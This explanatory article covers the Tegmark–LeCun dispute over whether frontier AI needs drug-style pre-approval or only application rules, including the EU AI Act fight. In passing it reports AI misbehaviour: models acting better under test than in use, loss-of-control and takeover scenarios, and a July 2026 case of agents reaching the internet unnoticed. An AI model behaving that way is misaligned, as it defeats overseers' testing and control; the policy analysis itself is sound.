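# Tegmark versus LeCun: should AI be approved before release, as drugs are, or regulated only in its applications?

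## What did Tegmark and LeCun say to each other?

Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun are scientists who have argued in public since 2023 about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Tegmark wants developers of the most powerful systems to show that they meet safety standards before release, as drug makers must with new medicines. LeCun accepts safety rules for products that use AI, such as driver assistance in cars, but opposes rules on the research and development behind them. He also says that campaigns like Tegmark's help a few large companies shut out competitors who publish their models. They shared a stage in Toronto in June 2023 and otherwise argued mostly on X, formerly Twitter.

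Tegmark is a Swedish-born physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studies machine learning with methods from physics. He is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for the regulation of powerful AI. The institute doesn't sell AI, but he has a stake in the outcome as a campaigner, because the institute gains influence when governments take the danger seriously.

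LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Until November 2025 he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's owner, which let anyone download its Llama language models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, a 2023 news report, suggested a commercial motive for this policy: Llama might become the Android of AI, with outside developers building on it and Meta selling services around it. The report added that a researcher of LeCun's standing could choose his employer, and that he may have started the open policy himself. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that LeCun left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence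 (AMI) Labs, partly because Meta had committed itself entirely to language models, which he thinks will never reach humanlike intelligence. He no longer speaks for Meta, but his new company does the kind of research he wants governments not to regulate.

### Terms

Pre-approval forbids releasing a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence that it is safe enough. An application rule covers a particular use of AI, such as driving or diagnosis, rather than the underlying model, which is the trained program that many products can share. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A law can single out such models by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Internal use is a developer's use of a model it has not released to the public, so a rule that applies only at release does not cover it.

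A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify its learned parameters, the numbers that training produces. LeCun usually says "open source", a looser term that can also include code and data. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Existential risk, often called "x-risk" on social media, covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

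### From the pause letter to the Munk Debate

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Later that month more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of anything more powerful for six months. *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Munk Debates' announcement of the Toronto event, credits Tegmark and Elon Musk with leading the effort. Bengio also signed. The news site DailyAI mistakenly lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories. Both signed a later statement that warned of extinction but did not ask for a pause.

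LeCun objected within days, writing on X on 2 April that people were "hyperventilating" about AI only because they believed in a "hard take-off", the idea that a superintelligent machine dooms humanity the minute someone turns it on. He called this idea preposterously stupid. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argue against the moratorium.

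He also answered Tegmark directly that month. He wrote that until somebody had a halfway credible design for human-level AI, they were discussing "the sex of angels", an old phrase for a pointless scholarly quarrel. The worst that could happen, he argued, was that engineers would fail to make such machines safe and so would not deploy them. This assumes that developers would see the danger in time and that all of them would then hold back. Much of the two men's debate since has been about whether to believe those assumptions.

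They debated on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Tegmark and Bengio spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. The motion concerned only whether AI poses such a threat, but the speakers went on to discuss policy.

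Just before the debate, The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed all four debaters. Tegmark described three routes to disaster. First, an AI system might pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals and destroy people as a by-product, as humans have destroyed other species by clearing their forests. Second, a malicious person might order an obedient system to kill people. Third, companies that replace human managers with AI might outcompete those that don't, and the same might happen among armies and governments, leaving people with no control and no economic role. He contrasted AI, which he called a "total wild west", with biotechnology, where a company must persuade experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe before selling it.

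LeCun told the same interviewer that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said that demanding proof that human-level AI would be safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had yet invented the design. Engineers would have to build such a machine deliberately, he argued, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which they could run in isolation and switch off, and improving them step by step. They would not give it a drive to dominate, which he thought humans had because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Bad actors might get powerful AI, but he said the good people were more numerous and better funded and would have stronger AI. If safety proved impossible, he said, developers would stop, as they had with nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets.

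The Orion example does not fully address Tegmark's worry, which concerns private firms in a race. By LeCun's own account the US government paid for that project, so it shows a public funder giving something up. Tegmark thought the race had already led developers to abandon the caution that researchers once recommended, since they had connected their systems to the internet and taught them to write code. LeCun called current language models "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by designs that people could control better. He said that nobody had built the replacement he had in mind, "so we don't know if it works". The bet runs until mid-2028. Kahn notes that in January 2026 language models still underlay all the leading systems.

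Tegmark opened the debate by attacking a post in which LeCun had said that engineers would make AI safe by iterative refinement, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. Tegmark said that trial and error may work for weaker technologies, but not for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence, where a single failure could do too much damage. This is a better objection to the turbojet comparison than one about timing, because early jet engines could fail without killing everyone. Tegmark also asked what would stop a user from giving an obedient machine a monstrous goal. LeCun later said he had responded by asking Tegmark, an MIT physicist, why he wasn't worried that some students in his nuclear physics class could be "baby Hitlers". The summary also records the comparison with medicines and the demand that developers carry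 the burden of proof.

The vote went narrowly to LeCun's side. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The first result shown was 61 to 39, and the final tally was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) therefore records a three-point swing and a win for the opposing team. Munk Debates (2023) says in a separate notice that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. This misreads the figure, because three points is the net shift and more people may have switched in both directions. Nobody has published how many people answered the email. A shift that small could easily be chance,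 and nearly two thirds of those who voted still saw an existential threat.

### The posts of October 2023

The longest written exchange came on 29 October 2023, three days before Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. Tegmark wrote on X that he would love to hear LeCun make "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, for seeing that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk. The remark about lobbying was a dig at LeCun, then an executive at Meta. Tegmark listed seven people who had made that case: Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He had asked LeCun for arguments but relied heavily on names himself, and three of the seven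 ran companies that were building frontier models.

LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio only of "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research and development. He said that if their "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which Tegmark himself would call a catastrophe.

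So LeCun accused the three executives of trying to capture regulation, and the three scientists of supplying them with material. He did not say exactly who wanted the ban, though the order of his sentences suggests he meant the executives. He also did not say that Tegmark shared their purpose. The Decoder's report wrongly named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in place of Amodei, and wrongly said that LeCun was addressing Hinton, Bengio and Russell. LeCun's post, reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, names Amodei and mentions Russell only later, in a list of academics LeCun considers atypical.

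LeCun wrote that the "vast majority" of his academic colleagues favoured open research and that Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and Russell were "singular-but-vocal exceptions". He cited no survey. VentureBeat reported that the week before, Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other academics and experts in proposing a framework for governing AI risks. There were therefore more than four exceptions, though 24 people could still be a small minority of the field.

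LeCun next objected that Tegmark ignored human agency, writing as if AI were a natural phenomenon when people they both knew were building it. He said that asking to regulate research and development, rather than products, assumed that those people were "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil". That does not follow, because a regulator can check a chemist's new drug without thinking the chemist is evil. Tegmark's argument from competition also works even if every developer means well, since each may fear that a less careful rival will get there first.

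LeCun wrote that he had made concrete proposals for safety. He argued that an AI system driven by objectives, including guardrails, would be safe and controllable because humans would set both. He said language models did not work this way, so Tegmark should not extrapolate from their faults. In June LeCun had said that nobody knew whether this design would work, but he did not repeat that doubt in his October text. Even if the design is sound, it does not protect anyone from systems that developers build differently.

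The rest of LeCun's post was about openness. He expected AI systems to become the repository of all human knowledge and culture, which would require people everywhere to contribute to them, much as they do to Wikipedia. He argued that this was possible only if the systems were open. If regulation killed open-source AI, he wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everyone's "digital diet", and he asked what that would mean for democracy and cultural diversity. "THIS is what keeps me up at night," he wrote. Tegmark soon replied. By LeCun's account, he asked again why AI would not kill everyone and said that existential risk had nothing to do with open source. Tegmark was right logically, because the costs of a remedy don't make the danger any smaller. But LeCun's point about concentrated power still matters when choosing a remedy.

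Hinton joined in on 31 October. Ng had told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and pointed out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun replied with a milder charge, that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research and protect their business by banning open research, code and models. Hinton's departure is good evidence about his own motives, but it does not rebut this charge, because lobbyists can use a sincere warning just as well as an insincere one. In another post that day, Hinton sarcastically suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons "to make them safer", since the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. He was mocking an argument that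 LeCun had used in June.

LeCun was less consistent about the executives. He posted that Meta was at least one big company "not lying about AI existential risk", which implies that others were. He then added that he had not used the word "lying", and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong and convinced of their own superiority. In another post that autumn, he described Hassabis, at least, as sincere. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and denied seeking regulatory capture.

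On 1 November LeCun wrote that regulating product deployment was fine, and that it was necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels".

LeCun and Tegmark argued on X again later that month, this time over the European Union's AI Act. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus declared Tegmark the clear winner, though Marcus is an old opponent of LeCun's and said he was thrilled to see LeCun take a beating. Since then, the two have made their cases mainly in separate interviews and talks.

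## How would drug-style approval of AI work?

In a 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, Tegmark recommended something like a Food and Drug Administration for AI. MIT News summarised this as forcing companies to prove that their products were safe before releasing them. On 24 October that year, five days before his long exchange with LeCun on X, he gave a much fuller version in the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), written for a meeting organised by US senators.

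### What Tegmark has asked for

In the statement, Tegmark divided AI into three groups. Narrow systems do one kind of task. Controllable general-purpose systems do many, at best about as well as the brightest people, though perhaps better in some fields. Uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence, would far exceed people at almost everything. He wanted highly capable general-purpose systems and narrow systems meant for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, to pass an independent audit and obtain a licence before deployment. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable. Nobody would get a licence even to develop uncontrollable AI until the government was "absolutely certain" that it had sufficient safeguards.

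Before training, auditors would check the developer's safety and security procedures. Before deployment, they would weigh the expected benefits against the risks, including those of publishing the model's weights, which cannot be undone. The licence could restrict publication, and monitoring would continue for as long as the system was in use. Tegmark also asked for cybersecurity standards, with registration of large hardware purchases and training runs; a central federal authority for general-purpose AI; legal liability for developers; and public money for safety research. He thought existing agencies could handle much of narrow AI with minor changes, which is close to LeCun's position on products. But LeCun was right that Tegmark wanted to regulate research and development, since training runs are part of it.

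Two years later, in late 2025, Tegmark described a looser approach in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* includes the transcript. Tegmark said that a law could name the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government, without defining superintelligence. The company would then have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that its system was unlikely enough to cause those harms, but it could choose how to do so. He compared this to nuclear power, where by his account a company may choose any reactor design if it can show a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years.

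Tegmark added that he would sort systems into four classes by risk, in a passage that appears only in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a repost of the debate. Translation software would face very easy requirements, and advanced systems for designing DNA would face much stricter ones. He expected only the race to superintelligence to slow noticeably, because he thought nobody could yet make a safety case for it. He said he would be happy to start with a single requirement: a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the government.

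These versions set different standards. In the debate he spoke of harms "small enough to be acceptable", which is roughly the standard drug regulators apply. If they required absolute certainty, no medicine would reach the market.

The call by Tegmark's institute to prohibit superintelligence is separate from drug-style approval. The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Under an approval system, a company would make the case for its own product, whereas under the prohibition even a company with excellent evidence would have to wait for that wider agreement. Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little of the debate defending the prohibition. Tegmark said he had left the wording vague on purpose, to build political will for a law that experts could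 draft later. That is a reasonable use of a petition, but a signature on it is poor evidence of support for an approval agency. Tegmark himself said that people had signed for very different reasons, from national security to jobs to religion.

Tegmark was still asking for an "FDA for AI" in September 2026, after a bipartisan Senate briefing, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). The next month he debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) reports that neither man trusts companies to regulate themselves, and that both would limit an AI system's access to what its task requires. Hinton now wants an approval system too, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026).

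### How a drug gets approved

A company first studies a new compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving the compound to people, the company needs the FDA to grant it Investigational New Drug status. Phase I trials then look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients. The company submits the results in a new drug application, an enormous file that also covers manufacturing. The FDA then decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. After approval, the FDA can order more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

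The FDA is much weaker at the last stage, after a drug is approved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

Congress built the drug approval system slowly, mostly after disasters. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces it from a 1906 law on labelling to a 1938 law that required proof of safety before marketing, which Congress passed after a poisonous elixir killed more than a hundred people. Congress added a requirement for proof of efficacy in 1962, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that thalidomide had left more than a hundred thousand American babies without arms or legs. This is wrong, because the FDA had refused to approve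 the drug, which other countries had allowed. The true history supports his case better, because it shows pre-approval working.

The FDA steps in well before sale, when a company wants to test a drug on people. Clinical trials are part of research and development, so drug law does not follow LeCun's distinction between regulating research and regulating products. It leaves most laboratory work alone and applies once people outside the lab could get hurt.

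An AI regulator could require approval before training, internal use, a trial with selected customers or public release. Internal use seems the closest match to a human trial, because a capable model that writes code and runs programs inside a company can already do damage while its developers are still learning what it does. A rule that applied only at release would therefore be like a drug law that let companies run human trials without permission. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits on a shelf, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and use them. They therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs, or even the operation of large datacentres.

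### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they need approval, and they behave well because they will need it again for later products.

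Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why approval has worked for drugs. The regulator can tell what the product is and who makes it. It knows roughly what can go wrong and how to measure it. It can see whether companies have done the tests, and it would probably notice anyone developing or selling a drug in secret. The manageable number of companies and the medical profession's own standards make this easier.

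Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The main developers are well known, and training a frontier model takes so much computation that the owners of datacentres could probably detect it. Both could change if training gets cheaper, and a foreign developer could escape the rule.

An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug has a fixed chemical structure, whereas a developer can retrain a model after release, and customers can give it new tools or adjust its parameters. Any of these changes can make it more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide which ones required new approval. It could never keep up if it reviewed every update, but if it reviewed none, the model in use would soon differ from the one it had approved. Models with open weights make this problem worse, because anyone can change them without the developer or the regulator seeing.

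Measuring the danger is harder still. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they know how to detect it and estimate its frequency from large samples. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, people may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and that there may be other harms no one has thought of. Developers often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour, but testers mostly look for what they have already imagined. Financial regulators did the same before 2008, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices.

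A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might encourage this in advanced models. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a drug can't detect that it is being tested. Running more tests wouldn't solve the problem for AI, because a model that recognises tests could pass all of them. Examining a model's internal workings or testing it in realistic settings might help, but Carpenter and Ezell treat both methods as still developing.

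They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet. Their main reasons are the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcement. But they say this could change, as it did for drugs, where regulation and the science of testing developed together over most of a century. Lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, could supply some of the experience needed for effective approval. They admit that the weakness of waiting is that the worst risks might leave no chance to learn from the first mistake.

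The AI Now Institute, a research group studying the power of technology companies, reached a similar view. It brought together experts on drugs, law and computing and summarised their discussion in *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo that preceded the longer report. Both documents call an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. The institute found that the FDA's methods fit best for particular applications, because a reviewer can ask whether a product does its job safely but a general-purpose model has no single job. For the underlying models, it recommends at least clear documentation, including of the training data, and suggests looking to financial regulation for ways to handle risks that spread through a whole system.

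This only partly supports LeCun's position. The institute considers approval before sale the strongest point at which to regulate, and it is not arguing for waiting until a product has hurt someone. The FDA already reviews some medical devices that contain AI. A government could require pre-approval for particular applications without requiring it for the underlying models.

The institute's most useful point is about benefits. The FDA approves quite dangerous drugs for deadly diseases because it can compare their benefits to patients with their harms. To do this, its staff and the company agree on end points, the measurements that will count as success. Nobody has agreed on end points for a general-purpose model, and its maker seldom makes a claim specific enough to test. Tegmark's list of forbidden harms avoids part of this problem, because a tester can check whether a model gives useful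 help with a bioweapon without knowing all its other uses. But he also wants experts to decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms, which would require a measure of benefit.

The institute also argues that regulation can produce knowledge. Drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they could not sell them otherwise. Tegmark hopes for the same effect in AI. He told Ball that leading AI companies spend perhaps 1 percent of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials. The comparison is loose, since clinical trials also test whether a drug works, not just whether it is safe, but requiring approval does give companies a reason to study their products.

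### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that delaying approval also kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by opponents of AI licensing, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, and the essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed for approving a bad drug, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. The essay adds that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

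The bias towards caution is a serious problem, and an AI regulator would probably share it. The comparison of times is weaker, because the 10 to 15 years run from discovery and so include laboratory research that would take years under any law. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. A delayed model also differs from a delayed cure, because people can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. Tegmark replies that most benefits of AI don't require superintelligence, and that an accident could set progress back more than regulation would. In his Senate statement he blamed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 for the more than 30 years in which the United States authorised no new nuclear plants.

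The essay also calls approval of "speech-generating tools" a likely prior restraint, the legal term for government censorship before publication, which American courts rarely allow. This objection would be strong against a regulator that judged a model's opinions, but it seems weaker against a test of whether a model can break into computers, which is conduct more than speech. The AI Now Institute suggests that a rule on sale might be constitutionally safer than one on marketing.

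Ball's more developed alternative is to let society use a technology, have courts deal with the harms through liability, and gradually turn the lessons into industry standards and then law. Where AI makes a particular danger worse, he would put controls at physical bottlenecks, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. He argued that drug law shows the problem with a government fixing its assumptions too early, because the FDA's system of testing drugs on large populations is poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient.

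Tegmark asked whom a company held liable would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability works badly for the largest risks, since damages from a pandemic could exceed the value of any company. But he did not think extinction was realistic enough to justify a licensing system, and he doubted that the leading companies would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that thalidomide's makers would not have released their drug either if they had known its effects. This answer is persuasive, because a company with good intentions can still miss unexpected effects. It also applies to LeCun's assurance in 2023 that engineers would not deploy a machine they had failed to make safe.

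Ball's argument was stronger on how an agency might grow. He predicted that threatened industries and professions would use it to block useful AI, perhaps by demanding proof that a model would not cost jobs. Tegmark replied that he would start with one narrow requirement. Yet in his Senate statement he had asked auditors to consider ethics and the well-being of society, the kind of broad mandate Ball fears. A statute could confine the agency to a few catastrophic harms, but a later Congress could widen its mandate.

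Ball has also changed his mind in response to evidence. He opposed a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks because he doubted that models would soon be dangerous enough. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that could reason through problems in several steps, and he supported a narrower state law the following year. He told Tegmark that if credible experts could agree on a test, the companies would probably run it without a law requiring it. That may be true of an inexpensive test that everybody passes, but a veto matters when a company fails the test and wants to release its model anyway.

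### A worked example

Much of this disagreement comes down to probability, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a regulator could hold back one new model for a safety review. Let p be the chance that the model would otherwise cause severe harm, q the chance that review would prevent that harm, and H the size of the harm. Let t be the months of delay and b the benefit lost each month. Review pays if

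q·p·H > t·b

Suppose b is 1, so that one unit is a month of the model's benefits. Suppose also that review takes six months and would prevent half of all severe harms, and that such a harm would do 10,000 units of damage. The left side is then 0.5 × p × 10,000, or 5,000p, and the right side is 6. Review is worthwhile if p is more than 0.0012, or 0.12 percent.

Shapira asked both debaters for their probability of catastrophe. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent without regulation. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at well under 1 percent, perhaps 0.01 percent. Review loses 6 units in either case, but it saves 4,500 units if the probability is 90 percent and half a unit if it is 0.01 percent.

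These estimates are weak evidence. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball later said he had made his up on the spot because he doesn't think the concept is serious. Tegmark drew on a calculation he did with three MIT students. In their most optimistic scenario, one popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92 percent of the time, but that result covers only one method and depends on their assumptions. Both men were also talking about the whole future of AI, while p applies to one model. If Tegmark's 90 percent were spread evenly over a hundred releases, each would carry a risk of about 2.3 percent, still far above break-even.

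The other inputs matter as much. If the harm were a million units, a value someone might give extinction, the break-even point would drop to 0.0012 percent, and review would be worthwhile even on Ball's estimate. If review caught only one severe harm in a hundred, because models behaved well in tests, the original break-even point would rise to 6 percent. So someone can favour review while being sceptical about extinction, or be quite worried and still think review useless.

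The formula also leaves out the cost of running the agency, the good models it wrongly rejects, and the smaller harms it prevents. It doesn't account for foreign developers who release anyway, any loss of competition, or what regulators learn from one review that helps with the next.

### Two bills in Congress

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025, comes closer to Tegmark's main proposal. Knapp (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, writes in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that the act would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, mandatory testing counts as approval regulation only if the government can use the results to stop a release.

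Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a far stricter bill on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Tegmark's Senate proposal contained no general pause, and his refusal of licences and his institute's prohibition could both end if their conditions were met. The bill would also cover companies' internal use of AI, which a rule on release would not. Sanders's office cited a case from July 2026 in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

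## Can applications be regulated while research is left alone?

LeCun held his position before ChatGPT was released. In 2021, soon after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, he said he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. In January 2026 he told a group of British parliamentarians not to regulate research and development, but to regulate wherever AI is deployed and may have a big effect on people's rights, as quoted in CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026).

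LeCun has never opposed all regulation. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* he says that governments should step in when a product endangers the public, as they do with drugs, aeroplanes and cars. He took the same view of driving assistance in November 2023. He also told Ng that GPT-4 was product development rather than research, because OpenAI no longer revealed how its systems worked. Taken literally, these statements would let a government review a model like GPT-4 before it went on sale, which is half of what Tegmark wants.

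LeCun did not draw that conclusion, and he would mostly act later than Tegmark would. When asked what could justify a pause, he said a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real rather than imagined harm. He said early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that safety rules came step by step.

LeCun objects to limits on research, compute thresholds, and anything that would make open-source AI "illegal or difficult". The quoted phrase comes from a collection of his posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that in October 2023 he called regulating AI research "incredibly counterproductive". Fortune (2024) reproduced a July 2024 post in which he wrote that California's bill on catastrophic risks, SB 1047, would "essentially kill open source AI".

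LeCun sounded more accommodating when he spoke for Meta. In LeCun (2023), *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, given to the US Senate's intelligence committee, he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, standards for red-teaming and safety measures. Those would apply to models as well as to their uses. He may have meant voluntary codes, since he also praised the White House's voluntary commitments.

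### His reasons

LeCun first argues that the danger of AI depends on what people do with it, and that the law already covers many uses. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he told Wired that companies using AI in an industry such as pharmaceuticals must follow that industry's rules. Industry rules work well for a hospital or a bank, but they do less to stop a criminal who uses a model to write malware, because criminals don't submit their applications to a regulator.

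He also thinks current models are too limited to justify such alarm. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a 2026 speech at the United Nations in which he said that people had greatly overstated the dangers and that human-level AI would not arrive within two or three years. He said language models were smart only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That is a large exception, because breaking into a computer is largely a coding problem, and an attacker can also check whether an attempt worked.

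LeCun argues that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would be clever enough to give them good objectives. He applies this argument to future systems, and is much harsher about the ones companies now sell. He told the British parliamentarians that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and called this a very bad way to design them. In *Debating Technology*, a World Economic Forum discussion at Davos in early 2025, he again called language models "intrinsically unsafe", because a user can undo their safety training with a prompt unlike anything in it. He added that they weren't particularly dangerous, because they weren't particularly smart.

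By October 2026, LeCun was more reassuring. According to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning is extra training on chosen examples, and he had described its limits at Davos. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. Tegmark could agree with that and still disagree with LeCun about who sets the standards and when.

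Finally, LeCun fears how rules on research would be enforced. He recommended an essay in which Julian Togelius, a colleague at New York University, argued that regulating research would bring unacceptable policing and restrict the "freedom to compute". Togelius compared such rules to communist Romania's licences for typewriters. The comparison would be apt if officials inspected students' laptops, but it is weaker against a rule that applies only to training runs costing many millions of dollars, unless the rule is later extended to cheaper ones.

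### The fight over the EU AI Act

The European Union had to choose between these approaches in late 2023. Its original proposal was close to LeCun's view. It sorted uses of AI by risk and put most duties on whoever built the finished system, while the maker of an underlying model only had to cooperate. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the end of that year, notes that the Commission expected its strict rules to cover no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications.

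ChatGPT complicated this plan, because people could now use one model in thousands of ways that its maker had not foreseen. Under the position that national governments agreed in December 2022, a model's maker could avoid the strict rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. In June 2023, the European Parliament instead wanted makers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, to test for foreseeable risks and reduce them, with independent experts involved.

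Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, fought this. In a statement dated 16 November (preserved in Willison 2023), its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming language C, which can be used to write it. Mensch was right that a general tool has no single use for a regulator to judge. But someone writing malware in C must already know how to attack a network, whereas a capable model can supply that knowledge.

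France, Germany and Italy then proposed that makers of foundation models regulate themselves, with binding rules only for high-risk applications. Under this proposal, Meyer (2023) writes in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, the law would, for example, cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model inside it. Meyer suspected that the governments wanted to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

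Tegmark's Future of Life Institute replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that OpenAI charges for access to its models, so the models are products too. Its better argument was that a law regulating only applications would make small firms answer for defects they could not find or fix. The choice of training data affects every application built on a model, but a small firm building one of those applications can neither inspect that data nor retrain the model. The institute also thought voluntary codes were too weak, and noted that X had left the EU's code on disinformation.

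LeCun took Mistral's side, summarising its position as "regulate products, don't regulate technology". A post apparently by Tegmark called the proposed exemption a last-second attempt by big tech that would make the Act a "laughing-stock". In another collection of his posts on Hugging Face, LeCun answered that the real conflict was between open and closed AI. His list of companies on the open side included Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but also two big tech companies, Meta and IBM.

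Cédric O then joined the argument on X. He had been France's digital minister until 2022, had co-founded Mistral and was leading its lobbying. Tegmark told him that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios. Marcus adds that LeCun rushed to defend O, and that O had arguably reversed his view of regulation. Tegmark's complaint about lobbying was fair, but it was irrelevant to whether Mensch's argument was sound.

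Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. Every maker of a general-purpose model would have to document how it trained and tested the model, give the firms building on it the information they needed, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest this.

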